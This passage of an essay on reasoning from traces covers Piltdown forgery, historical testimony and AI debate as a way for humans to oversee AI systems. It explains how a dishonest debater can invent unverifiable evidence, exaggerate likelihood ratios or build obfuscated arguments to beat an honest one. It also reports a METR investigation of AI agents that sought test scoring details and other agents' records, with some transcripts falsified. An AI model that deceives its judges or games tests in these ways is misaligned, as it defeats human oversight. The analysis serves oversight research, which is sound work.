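The elephant teeth were genuine fossils brought from another place. In a radioactivity test, three pieces gave between 175 and 355 counts per minute, while fossils of about the same age from nearly a dozen sites in Europe and Asia gave no more than 28. A tooth from Ichkeul, in Tunisia, gave 195.

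These tests depend on different processes, including groundwater chemistry, protein decay and the mechanics of chewing, so an error in one would not carry over to the others. Their agreement is therefore strong evidence of forgery. The agreement among the original finds was much weaker evidence than it looked, because one person could have arranged it.

De Groote and colleagues later recovered DNA from the canine and from the molar found at the second site. The two sequences were the same and matched orang-utans from Borneo. DNA from the jaw was too poorly preserved to test, but the shape of its molars links it to the same animal. Scans showed that the forger had packed gravel into teeth and bones from both sites and used the same putty throughout. De Groote and colleagues conclude that there was probably one forger, most likely Dawson, who had complained in 1909 that he was still waiting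 for "the big 'find' which never seems to come along".

### How hard it is to fake the past

Cleland argues that it is difficult to fake a past event by planting traces, because the faking usually leaves other traces. A genuine trace will also usually come with others that rule out a fake.

Piltdown supports both points. The forger left scratches, putty and chromate, and could not make fresh bone lose its nitrogen. Traces that a real deposit would have produced were also missing. Fossils are extremely rare in the river gravels of Sussex, yet one small pit had yielded eighteen animal bones and teeth in a few years. Smith Woodward dug nearby in 1916, the year Dawson died, and found nothing. A new trench in 1950 also produced nothing.

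The scratches had been there from the start, but it took four decades for anyone to put this together. One reason is that nobody had pursued the idea of forgery far enough to test it. Another is that experienced excavators had seen some of the pieces come out of the ground. The museum also kept the originals locked away and gave most anatomists plaster casts, which couldn't be used to measure the nitrogen in the bone. De Groote and colleagues think that wider access to the originals might have exposed the fraud sooner.

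Cleland's claim therefore needs a condition, because the traces of a forgery will expose it only if someone suspects a forgery, can examine the evidence and knows what to test for. Debaters have reason to be suspicious, since each wins by catching the other in a lie, but a debate does not automatically give them access to the evidence.

### Witnesses who did not mean to testify

Historians have always had to deal with sources who wanted readers to believe something. In 1942, the French medievalist Marc Bloch divided historical evidence into intentional and unintentional testimony in *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*. Herodotus and memoirists gave intentional testimony, since they wrote to inform their readers. The prehistoric lake-dweller who threw kitchen scraps into the water to keep his hut clean left unintentional testimony, as did the merchants of medieval Lucca, who did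 not write their business letters for historians.

Bloch thought historians were right to rely more and more on people like these, whom he called "witnesses in spite of themselves". He suggested that anyone would rather have a few secret diplomatic papers from 1938 or 1939 than all the newspapers of those years.

Bloch acknowledged that such evidence can contain lies. People forged papal documents, and merchants and ambassadors sometimes deceived the people they wrote to. But they were not usually trying to mislead later historians, who may be asking about something else. Even a deliberate account can contain unintentional evidence. Bloch judged that at least three quarters of the early medieval lives of saints contain nothing reliable about the saints themselves. They are still invaluable evidence of how people lived and thought in the writers' own time, because the writers were not trying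 to explain that and so had no reason to distort it.

The Piltdown forger exploited the trust that people place in unintentional evidence. A jaw in a gravel pit looks as if nobody meant it to be found. Historians have to establish how it got there before they can trust it as much as they trust kitchen scraps.

### When agreement between witnesses counts

Bloch also wrote that the deeper the facts historians are after, the more they need converging evidence of very different kinds. Historians of the Germanic invasions of the Roman Empire, for instance, use graves and place names as well as chronicles. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker treats agreement between testimonies as a case of inferring a common cause. Historians have to ask whether the witnesses agree because of the event or because one copied another.

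Suppose one of 20 villagers burned down a barn, and each is equally likely to have done it. A witness tells the truth half the time and otherwise names one of the innocent villagers at random. If Tom did it, the witness names him with probability 1/2. If someone else did it, the witness names Tom with probability 1/38 (1/2 × 1/19). The likelihood ratio is 19, so the testimony raises the probability that Tom is guilty from 5% to 50%. If a second, independent witness of the same kind also names Tom, the combined ratio is 361 and the probability rises to 95%.

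So two unreliable witnesses can make a strong case, because they are unlikely to invent the same lie. But suppose both have a grudge against Tom and name him whenever they don't intend to tell the truth. Each will then certainly name Tom if he is guilty, and will name him half the time if he is not. The ratio of these probabilities is only 2 for one witness and 4 for both, so the probability of Tom's guilt is about 17%. The witnesses' shared interest makes their lies agree, even though they did not copy or speak to each other.

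If the second witness merely repeats the first, the ratio stays at 2. Piltdown's second site likewise provided no independent confirmation of the first, though it seemed to. Dawson was the only person known to have found anything there, and he never revealed exactly where it was.

Courts have developed rules for evidence from interested parties. American federal courts admit relevant evidence unless one of many rules excludes it. Judges can exclude relevant evidence if a danger such as misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. The hearsay rule generally excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert, largely because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker. A few charges also require corroboration. For example, a treason conviction in the United States requires two witnesses to the same act, unless the accused confesses in open court.

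AI debate could use similar rules. Developers could train debaters to avoid certain kinds of argument, or a mediator could remove those arguments before the judge reads them. But rules based on experience with human juries may not suit AI debaters, and some serve purposes other than finding the truth, such as keeping what clients tell their lawyers confidential.

### True evidence that misleads

A party doesn't need to forge anything to mislead a judge. Suppose that a company has run ten independent tests of a drug, and that each test gives the right answer 60% of the time. If the judge picks one test at random and it is favourable, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5. But if the company picks the test, the judge learns only that at least one of the ten was favourable. The ratio is then:

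(1 − 0.4¹⁰) / (1 − 0.6¹⁰) ≈ 1.006

The test is genuine, but it is now almost worthless as evidence, because the company could nearly always have found one like it.

The judge can recover some of the lost information by fixing an order for the evidence in advance. *Debates and Decisions*, by the economists Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), describes an earlier model by Fishman and Hagerty in which a speaker may show only one piece of evidence. The best rule in that model is to rank the pieces and treat a speaker who shows the third-ranked piece as admitting that the first two were unfavourable. In the drug example, showing the first test would have a ratio of 1.5, but showing the third would have a ratio of about 0.67 and so count against the drug.

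This works because the judge draws conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. Economists have found that such conclusions can lead speakers to reveal all the evidence. For example, a seller might have a car of quality 1 to 10 and an honest inspection certificate that she can show or hide but not alter. If buyers assumed that cars without a certificate were average, at 5.5, every seller with a car rated 6 or higher would show hers. The remaining cars would then average 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would show theirs too. The same reasoning would then lead sellers with a 3 to show theirs, and then sellers with a 2. In the end only the seller with the worst car has nothing to gain by showing the certificate, so buyers can correctly assume that a hidden certificate means a 1.

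Milgrom and Roberts's 1986 paper *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* used this kind of reasoning to examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In their model, the parties can withhold information but cannot lie. They found that competition may be unnecessary, as with the single car seller, if the judge is sophisticated and knows both what the parties want and what kinds of information there are.

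A less sophisticated or less well-informed judge can't rely on one party, and generally can't rely on several either, because ten sellers who all want high prices will all hide the same defect. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for much of what the judge lacks. If a naive judge is about to reach the wrong conclusion, one side would benefit from the right conclusion and has the evidence to correct the mistake. This is the best argument for having two debaters, since the judge no longer has to work out what each is hiding.

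### A judge who can hear only two arguments

The naive judge in that case has time to hear everything. Glazer and Rubinstein consider a judge who doesn't. In their example, a question has five aspects, each of which supports one of two debaters, and whoever has at least three in his favour should win. Both debaters know which aspects support whom, but the judge doesn't and can hear only two arguments. The debaters cannot lie, and each argument proves that one aspect favours the debater who makes it.

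The five aspects can fall in 32 ways (2⁵), and Glazer and Rubinstein count how many of these let the wrong debater win. If only one debater speaks and wins by proving any two aspects, the judge errs in the ten cases where exactly two aspects favour the speaker. A better rule requires the two aspects to come from the same group, either {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5}. Anyone with three aspects in his favour must have two in the same group, so a deserving speaker always wins. An undeserving speaker wins in only four cases, one for each pair the rule accepts, and no rule for a single speaker produces fewer errors.

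If both debaters speak at the same moment, with one argument each, the minimum is five errors, which is worse than hearing only one side. If they speak in turn, the minimum is three. One rule that achieves it is:

| If the first debater proves | the second wins only by proving |
|---|---|
| aspect 1 | aspect 2 |
| aspect 2 | aspect 3 or 5 |
| aspect 3 | aspect 4 |
| aspect 4 | aspect 2 or 5 |
| aspect 5 | aspect 1 or 4 |

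If the first debater has only aspects 1 and 2, he wins undeservedly by proving aspect 1, because his opponent can't reply with aspect 2. The same thing happens if he has only aspects 3 and 4. In the third error, the first debater has aspects 1, 3 and 5 and should win, but he loses because his opponent has an answer to each of them.

All five aspects matter equally, but only some replies succeed under this rule. Suppose the first debater proves aspect 1. If the second replies with aspect 3, the judge can infer that the second debater could not prove aspect 2, and there is a 75% chance that the first debater deserves to win. If the reply is aspect 2, that chance is only 20%. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has a pair of aspects, such as 1 and 3 here, neither of which is a successful reply to the other. The result can therefore depend on which one is raised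 first.

People seem to judge replies in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students in Tel Aviv to imagine a debate about whether education was improving in the world's capitals. An opponent had shown that it had worsened in Bangkok. The students had equally good evidence of improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, but could cite only one of these cities. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, although its closeness to Bangkok is irrelevant to the question.

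Ordinary habits of judgment may still be far from optimal. A natural rule for the five cities would require the opponent to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one from outside the Far East. That rule produces seven errors, while requiring a single speaker to prove two cities from the same group would produce only four. Adding an opponent can therefore make a judge worse off if the rule for weighing replies is poor.

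### Why one proof can be enough

All these errors disappear if the debaters can make claims without proving them. In a variant that Glazer and Rubinstein mention, the first debater names three aspects that he says favour him, and the second wins only by proving that one of them doesn't. If the first debater deserves to win, he can name three that do favour him, and nobody can refute him. If he doesn't, at most two favour him, so he must include a false one, which his opponent can expose. The judge therefore always decides correctly and never has to check more than one proof.

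In *Partial Provability in Communication Games* (1992), Lipman and Seppi found that interested parties can reveal everything to a decision-maker even when they can prove very little. They mention trials, lobbying and political debates as examples. In *Robust Inference in Communication Games with Partial Provability* (1995), they looked for rules that lead to correct conclusions even when the judge knows very little about the speakers' preferences or strategies. They found that surprisingly little has to be provable if the judge knows that the speakers want different things. As Glazer and Rubinstein describe it, the judge can believe one party's claim unless the other refutes it.

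The prime-counting debate works much the same way. Alice's total stands unless Bob can trace an error in it to a number the judge can test. In both cases, a liar has to make a claim that the opponent can refute, so the honest debater has the largest possible advantage even though the judge checks almost nothing.

### What happens without each condition

This guarantee holds only if the debaters have opposed interests, they have access to the same evidence, and some proofs are impossible to fake. The debate in which the first debater names three aspects is simple enough to show what goes wrong when each condition fails.

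Suppose first that both debaters want the first one to win. He can name any three aspects, and his opponent will say nothing. This silence is no longer informative, because the opponent has no reason to speak. The judge always decides for the first debater and is wrong in 16 of the 32 cases, no better than tossing a coin.

Now suppose that their interests are opposed but the second debater has a proof of each aspect in his favour only half the time. The first debater, who doesn't know which proofs are missing, will always take the chance. If he has exactly two aspects, he needs to name one false one and gets away with it half the time. If he has only one, he needs two false ones and succeeds a quarter of the time, and if he has none he succeeds an eighth of the time. The expected number of errors is

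10 × 1/2 + 5 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/8 ≈ 6.4

out of 32, or about one in five. The judge is still right more often than not, but an unrefuted claim is no longer certain to be true. If a debater makes a claim whether or not it is true, and the opponent can refute it with probability q when it is false, then the opponent's silence favours the claim by a ratio of

1 / (1 − q)

If true claims are never refuted, an opponent's failure to refute a claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 10 when he could refute 90% of false claims, but only by 2 when he could refute half of them. As with the missing crater, the strength of the evidence from finding nothing depends on how likely there was to be something to find. At Piltdown, anatomists who had only casts could refute very little, so their failure to expose the jaw was poor evidence that it was genuine.

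Finally, suppose the debaters have opposed interests and the same evidence, but either can forge a proof the judge will accept. The second debater can now "refute" any claim, including a true one, and so always wins. The judge is again wrong in 16 of 32 cases. As with the unrevealed coin, neither side presents a fact that the judge can check.

Disclosure costs can weaken the guarantee even when all three conditions hold. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied parties who bear a cost for disclosing verifiable evidence. Under some conditions, each discloses less when it expects the other to disclose more, and an additional informant can leave the judge worse off. They found the opposite when the cost falls on hiding or falsifying evidence, with each party disclosing more when it expects the other to do so. This suggests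 that debate rules should make evidence easy to disclose and penalize concealment.

Even a debate without errors is limited by the evidence. In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, the right answer is by definition the one that most of the aspects support. If the aspects are traces of a hidden event, most of them may support the wrong answer. Suppose that two answers are initially equally probable, and that each of five independent traces favours one of them with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each trace then has a 75% chance of supporting the true answer, and a majority of the five does so about 90% of the time. No debate about those five traces, even an honest one, can do better than that on average, but two more traces of the same quality would raise the figure to about 93%.

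## What plays the part of a trace in an AI debate

In Glazer and Rubinstein's example, the judge knows in advance that each aspect of the question favours one side or the other. In a debate about a real event, someone first has to find the evidence, check it and work out which side it favours. Geologists do all of this too, but the work falls to different people.

The philosopher Mary Hesse divided the features of an analogy into positive ones, which both cases share, negative ones, which are known differences, and neutral ones, which nobody has settled yet. Skarpelis (2026), in *From Archives to Algorithms*, uses her scheme to compare historical archives with text generated by AI models. It works equally well for comparing geology with debate:

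| Part of the inference | Geology | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden fact | an asteroid impact | the answer in dispute |
| Traces | iridium, shocked quartz | documents, quotations and measurements the judge can confirm |
| Who searches | any researcher, for decades if necessary | two debaters, within one debate |
| Who knows how such traces form | specialists | mainly the debaters |
| Who decides | other researchers, who can reopen the question | one judge, at the end |

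The judge of an AI debate reasons from traces to a hidden fact, as a historical scientist does, but the search for traces differs because one of the two debaters gains by hiding the best evidence. The opponent can at least point out what is missing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments where a judge had only one human adviser, many of the judge's errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

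Debaters in most experiments can read a passage that contains the answer, while the judge cannot. Nobody has such a passage for most questions about the past, so even an honest debater debating them has to infer the answer and may get it wrong. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did not ask judges to punish exposed lies as heavily as possible, partly because honest debaters make mistakes and it can be hard to tell whether a debater lied.

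Hesse would call the knowledge of how traces form a neutral part of the analogy. Mineralogists already knew what shatters quartz, but a debate judge may have to rely on the opposing debaters to learn how strongly a trace supports a claim.

### Checkable facts and bare assertions

A debater's statement that the landlord's rent book excuses the miller from paying in 1786 is only an assertion unless the judge can open the rent book and check. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on research at New York University and Anthropic, Bowman (2023) asks debaters to support factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as links to scientific papers or code that the judge can run.

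The judge in an AI debate may need to check very little. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two debaters can see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge cannot. The debaters can say whatever they like, but each may reveal only one pixel, which cannot be faked. Alice says, truthfully, that a spot in the photograph is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the small rectangle she has drawn. They continue until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. If Bob knows that a claim about a pixel is false, he can win by revealing that pixel, so if he leaves it hidden, he effectively admits that the claim is true. Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie.

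Alice gives no evidence for most of what she says in this game, but her statements still help the judge because they commit both players to details. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, think such commitments are critical to debate, since a true account is easier to keep consistent. A debater who says that a mill was still working in 1795 also implies that it had a miller, customers and probably a rent. The opponent can look for evidence against any of these.

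### Whether an AI system's output can be evidence

Debaters are AI systems, so it matters whether an AI system's output can count as a trace. Archaeologists face a similar question with IberianVoxel, a system that completes broken Iberian pots as three-dimensional models. Archaeologists who examined its work rated it between good and very good.

In *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?*, Khosrowi and Finn imagine a more capable system, AlphaPot. Its makers train it on scans of pots with parts removed, and it learns to restore them accurately. Someone then gives it a broken pot whose missing pieces would show where it came from, and it produces a plausible whole pot. Archaeologists could treat the restoration as a hypothesis that still needs evidence, or as evidence they can use to argue about ancient trade.

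Khosrowi and Finn argue that the reconstruction is at least higher-order evidence, the philosopher Wendy Parker's term for evidence that other evidence exists. An archaeologist who has never seen the thousands of pots in the training data can learn something about them from it. They suggest more tentatively that the reconstruction may also be new "synthetic evidence", because the system can extract patterns that no person could find in the same pots. They add that only well-designed systems are likely to be reliable, and that historians would still have to interpret the results.

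Skarpelis is more doubtful. Even a badly biased archive is tied to real people and events. The records of the Inquisition mostly reflect the inquisitors' questions, but contradictions and slips in them can reveal how the accused saw the world. A strange detail in a model's output is more likely to reveal something about the model or its training data.

The likelihood ratio can settle part of this disagreement. If tests on pots with known shapes showed that AlphaPot restores a spout to 90% of the pots that had one and to 15% of those that did not, a restored spout would have a ratio of 6. It would be evidence, like a reading from an imperfect instrument, as long as the new pot resembled those tested. Skarpelis's objection is much stronger against a model that speaks in the voice of an eighteenth-century miller, because nobody could run such a test on it. Even a good reconstruction isn't independent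 of the pots the system learned from, so an archaeologist who cites both would be counting some of the evidence twice.

A debater's testimony is weaker evidence than AlphaPot's output, because training rewards the debater for persuading the judge. But a debater could run a tested tool in front of the judge, and its opponent could rerun it with different inputs.

### An invented debate about a mill

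The following debate is invented, including all the numbers. Alice says that a flood destroyed a certain mill in the 1780s. Bob says that the mill stood until its owner pulled it down in the 1790s. The judge starts with odds of 1 to 2 against the flood. There are five genuine traces, which are independent of one another:

| Trace | Probability if Alice is right | Probability if Bob is right | Likelihood ratio |
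|---|---|---|---|
| The rent book excuses the miller from a year's rent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| River gravel lies inside the ruined walls | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| A broken millstone lies downstream | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 |
| A vicar's diary of the decade mentions no damage | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1/2 |
| A map of 1791 still shows the mill | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 |

The map is weaker evidence than it looks because mapmakers often copied older maps. The combined ratio is:

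4 × 5 × 3 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 10

The judge's odds move from 1:2 to 10:2, or 5:1, so the probability of the flood is about 83%. Alice wins even though Bob has real evidence for his side.

This result depends on the judge hearing everything. Kovařík and Carey analyse debates of this kind, in which the logarithms of the ratios simply add up, and find that each side does best by showing its strongest evidence. If the rules limit how many traces each side can show, the outcome is:

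| Traces allowed per side | Alice shows | Bob shows | Combined ratio | Probability of the flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gravel | map | 1.7 | 45% |
| 2 | gravel, rent book | map, diary | 3.3 | 63% |
| 3 | gravel, rent book, millstone | map, diary | 10 | 83% |

When Alice and Bob each present one trace, the judge narrowly sides with Bob. Alice has more evidence, but the rules prevent her from using most of it.

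The order of speakers makes no difference in this debate. In other kinds of debate, the last speaker may have an advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the order would greatly change the debaters' rewards, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

The verdict also depends on the judge's starting odds. A judge who began at 1 to 20 would end at 1 to 2 after hearing the same five traces, and would decide for Bob. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* points out that people often rely on their prior beliefs and that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit this.

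Bowman's rules might leave the mill question undecided. He wants a judge to stay at 50–50 unless one side has made a fully satisfactory case, even if one side argued much better, and he expects a successful case to be "pretty close to a proof". This protects the judge from confident mistakes. But the debaters' rewards depend on the judge's stated confidence, so a judge who reports 50% when the evidence supports 83% gives Alice no reward for being right. For circumstantial evidence to favour honesty, the judge must be willing to report intermediate probabilities such as 83%.

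### When the judge cannot check

Now suppose that the judge cannot open the rent book. If the entry doesn't exist, Alice invents it with probability f. When the flood really happened, the judge hears of an entry either because it exists, which has a probability of 0.8, or because it doesn't and Alice makes it up. The same reasoning applies when there was no flood, so the likelihood ratio becomes:

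(0.8 + 0.2f) / (0.2 + 0.8f)

Invention does even more damage to a smoking gun. The last column of this table shows a trace with a probability of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.005 if it is false:

| Chance of inventing a missing trace (f) | Ratio for the rent book | Ratio for the smoking gun |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 34 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

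If debaters invent half of all missing traces, the smoking gun is no stronger evidence than the rent book. A trace that would almost never exist without the event is strong evidence because it is so rare, and it stops being rare once a debater can make it up. In general, if debaters invent a fraction f of missing traces, the likelihood ratio can never be higher than 1/f.

The formula assumes that Alice invents evidence as readily when she is right as when she is wrong, which is reasonable for a debater that cares only about winning. If honest debaters never invented anything, the ratio for the rent book would be 0.8 / (0.2 + 0.8f). When f is above 0.75, this ratio is below 1, so a reported entry would count against the flood.

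If the judge can check none of the five traces, and each side invents the traces it lacks half the time, the combined ratio falls from 10 to about 1.4. The flood's probability is then only 41%, so Alice loses even though everything she said was true. The other side's ability to lie therefore hurts an honest debater, because a sensible judge has to discount all unverified evidence. A judge who didn't would be easier for a liar to fool.

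One check may be enough to prevent this, as in Glazer and Rubinstein's debate about three named aspects. If Bob has also read the rent book and says the entry isn't there, the judge only has to look at that page.

### What an honest advantage depends on

Genuine traces tend to favour the truth. Whether or not there was a flood, there is an 80% chance that the rent book supports whoever is right, and this is where an honest advantage can come from. Whether it affects the verdict depends on five conditions:

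1. Traces of the event exist, and the debaters can find them.
2. The judge can confirm them.
3. They come from separate sources.
4. The true answer is one of those under debate.
5. The judge can tell roughly how probable each trace is under each answer.

If the archive burned down and a later flood washed away the ruins, neither debater has useful evidence to show the judge. The judge then has only the odds from before the debate, so the honest debater wins only if those odds already favoured the truth.

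Most of the traces may survive and still not be enough. Kovařík and Carey describe questions where the answer depends on every piece. Suppose Alice has to prove that the miller paid rent in each of ten years, and the judge thinks each payment as likely as not. After she has shown five receipts, the judge gives her claim a probability of only 3% (1/32), and after nine, only 50%. Bob just has to avoid producing the receipts himself. A single missing piece can also hide the answer completely, as with the two cards that reveal a coin toss only together. If two brothers kept selling the mill back and forth, one doubtful sale could leave the judge at 50% on who owned it last.

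A judge who can see a document may still be unable to confirm it. If Alice supplies a photograph of the rent book, the judge has to trust that she didn't fake the photograph. Skarpelis notes that deepfakes, realistic fakes made with AI, have cast doubt on recordings and images that people used to trust. The judge therefore needs a way to reach the archive without going through Alice.

The mill's traces may also be less independent than they seem. A flood in 1840, long after the owner had pulled the mill down, could have left both the gravel and the millstone. If so, finding the millstone may add almost nothing to finding the gravel, and the two together would have a ratio of about 5 instead of 15. The combined ratio would then fall from 10 to 3.3, and the probability that a flood destroyed the mill would fall from 83% to 63%. An opponent is useful here because Bob has a strong incentive to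 mention the 1840 flood.

Perhaps the mill burned down in 1785. A landlord might well excuse the rent after a fire, so the rent book would support Alice's answer even though it is wrong. An audience member at Bowman's talk asked what happens when both debaters are confidently wrong because neither has the right theory. Bowman replied that the method then depends on the human checking the sources and the logic. But checking the sources wouldn't reveal the fire, because all five traces are genuine. Bowman's debates offer only two answers. Letting the debaters choose their own, as Irving and colleagues do, would help more, because Bob could then win by proposing a fire.

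The judge also has to know how often landlords excused rent for other reasons, such as a bad harvest. Irving and colleagues generally want a debater to win by finding a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments. They recognize that this works badly when a strong case consists of many weak pieces of evidence, since Bob can truthfully object that bad harvests also led landlords to excuse rent. They would therefore have debaters state how confident they are in each point, and let opponents attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it. If Alice claims a ratio of 4, she has already allowed for bad harvests, but if she claims 40, Bob can show that she has overstated her evidence.

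Debaters can sometimes make the ratio checkable. If Bob doubts Alice's figure of 0.2 for the rent book, she can show the judge the rent books of fifty mills that never flooded, ten of which record that a year's rent was excused. The Piltdown investigators did much the same when they compared the ape-like jaw with hundreds of others.

All this takes time, and a dishonest debater can waste it. Kovařík and Carey describe misleading objections that are quick to raise but slow to answer. Bob might point out, correctly, that the clerk who signed the rent book died in 1780. Alice then has to use a turn to show that his son had the same name and took over his job. If Bob raises enough such objections, the judge may run out of patience before Alice can mention the millstone.

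These conditions also apply outside debates. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to establish the motives of AI agents involved in a security incident at OpenAI that July. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. By tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts, it estimated that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. An AI analysis of 100 agents found that about 60% mainly wanted to learn how a test was scored, and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. But 97 of the agents showed signs of interest in the scoring and 89 showed signs of interest in solutions or records, so neither sign is strong evidence of an agent's main motive. METR did not check the classifications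 in detail, and about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries. It also did not investigate how training had produced the motives. METR relied heavily on an AI model to read the records, and that model was one of the two involved in the incident. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected them.

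## Arguments whose flaw the honest debater cannot find

In the debate about the mill, Bob could expose an invented entry because he knew which page of the rent book the judge should read. But a debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a fatal error that neither debater can feasibly locate. It can defeat an honest debater even when the judge can check any step.

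### How the problem appeared

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of human judges. The problems involved things like icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Judges had to pass a critical reasoning test and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but would struggle to find the answer alone.

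The researchers found ways to block several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so the researchers let the opponent question a teammate of that debater who had seen the debate only up to the point where the word appeared. They found no way to block obfuscated arguments. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied.

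A version in formal logic shows how. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and that neither debater can settle. She then asserts two things:

1. A
2. If A, then F

Together these imply F, so at least one must be false. If A is true, then "if A, then F" is false. If A is false, her first assertion is false, but "if A, then F" counts as true by the conventions of logic. Bob knows that exactly one of the two is wrong, but he can't say which.

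Alice can defend each assertion by splitting it the same way, using new statements that nobody can settle. This gives four assertions, one of them false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024, and still only one is false. A judge who examines one at random will find it sound 99.9% of the time.

### Why honest arguments look the same

Barnes and Christiano also give an example about RSA-2048, a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. The honest debater argues that the number has smaller factors because a standard test shows it isn't prime, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it has no factor below some number X and none above X either. The honest debater can't tell which half is wrong, because a reliable way to tell would let them factor the number. But the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, that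 one of its steps must be wrong and nobody can say which.

If the judge follows an argument down to a single step, that step is always right in the honest argument and almost always right in the dishonest one. The judge can reliably tell the two apart only by checking a large share of the steps.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would cause trouble, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that errors in the proof are much easier to find than factors of the number. The dishonest debater's failure to find an error would then be good evidence for the proof. But if an opponent would find one error in a thousand, his failure to refute a claim supports it with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.001. In the physics debates, the judge had no good way to tell whether a debater would be likely to find an error if there was one.

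Honest arguments about physics were also long, and many of them could be undermined by a single error. Two that Barnes and Christiano published had about 30 statements each, with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single statement, which Barnes and Christiano call "probably unreasonable".

Sometimes the honest debater has a good reason to trust an argument but can't convey it. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may sense that one approach is clean and another will become messy. Each solved problem supports the hunch a little, but nobody could lay out all of them in a debate. To the judge, they resemble traces that should exist according to Lewis's asymmetry but are too dispersed for any detective to read.

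The resemblance is imperfect, because the physicist has already read the traces. The judge could therefore test the hunches without hearing the reasons for them. If the physicist distrusts 90% of flawed approaches and 10% of sound ones, that distrust is evidence of a flaw with a likelihood ratio of 9, whatever the reason for it. The test works only where someone knows the answers to similar problems, and a debater could still lie about its hunch.

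### Chains and bundles

Obfuscation works best on chains of reasoning, in which every step has to be right. If a chain has 100 steps, each 99% reliable, and the errors are independent, the probability that every step is right is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

A conclusion supported by many independent traces can remain probable even if several of them prove worthless. Suppose that the odds of a flood were 1 to 100 beforehand, and that ten independent traces each favour it by 3 to 1. Together they raise its probability to 99.8%. If three of them prove worthless, the other seven still raise it to about 96%.

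Barnes and Christiano allow for arguments whose flaw the honest debater cannot find. They suggest trusting an argument if it is short enough to search for flaws, or so robust that it would take many flaws to make it wrong. The next few paragraphs apply this suggestion to circumstantial evidence, based on an inference from the arithmetic and not an experimental finding.

Alice needs only one false step to win dishonestly with a chain of 100 steps. If Bob has no idea where it is, he has to check 95 steps to have a 95% chance of finding it. Suppose instead that Alice says two thirds of a large collection of traces support her, when at most half do. A single hidden flaw is no longer enough for her to win, because at least a quarter of the traces she relies on must be false, and Bob has a 96% chance of finding one by checking 11.

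A case that rests on one decisive trace, such as the shocked quartz, is also hard to obfuscate because Bob knows what to check.

Traces that seem independent may rely on a shared assumption. Each trace depends on reasoning about how old it is and how it formed, and a flaw in reasoning that all the traces share can undermine them all. The case for a human ancestor at Piltdown seemed to rest on several independent finds, but every find depended on the assumption that nobody had planted it. The claim that the traces are independent is therefore another step in the argument that may be false in a way neither debater can show.

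Alice can also hide her error in the likelihood ratios. Suppose each of the ten traces really favours the flood by 1.5 to 1, but she says 3 to 1. Each exaggeration is modest, so Bob may be unable to show that any one figure is wrong. Together, though, they raise the combined ratio from about 58 to 59,049, and the probability of the flood from 37% to 99.8%. A few large errors therefore distort a convergent case much less than many small ones in the same direction.

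### Writing out the whole argument

One reply to the problem is to make the debater who defends an answer write out everything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, analyse a protocol that, in its simplest form, has three steps:

1. Alice writes out all her reasoning, and wherever it calls for human judgment she predicts what a person would say.
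2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question, and Alice wins if it is right.

Where human answers vary, Alice states a probability and Bob can challenge the figure.

They prove that if solving the problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs only about T log T steps, and the number of human judgments stays constant as T grows. This holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. Obfuscation fails because Bob can see the whole argument and has enough computing power to go through it step by step.

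The drawback is that Alice has to produce the whole argument in steps a person could check. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that quickly give it an answer, even when the version people can follow is too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers letting Alice argue with her shortcuts and expand only the step that Bob challenges. This saves a great deal of work, but Bob may not know which of her steps is false, so she can obfuscate the argument again.

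The same article describes a possible fix. If Alice claims to know that a number has no factors in a certain range, Bob can multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. Because he knows the product's factors, he can expose her if she bluffs. But for some problems, it is too hard to make up a similar one with a known answer.

### Making Alice find the error

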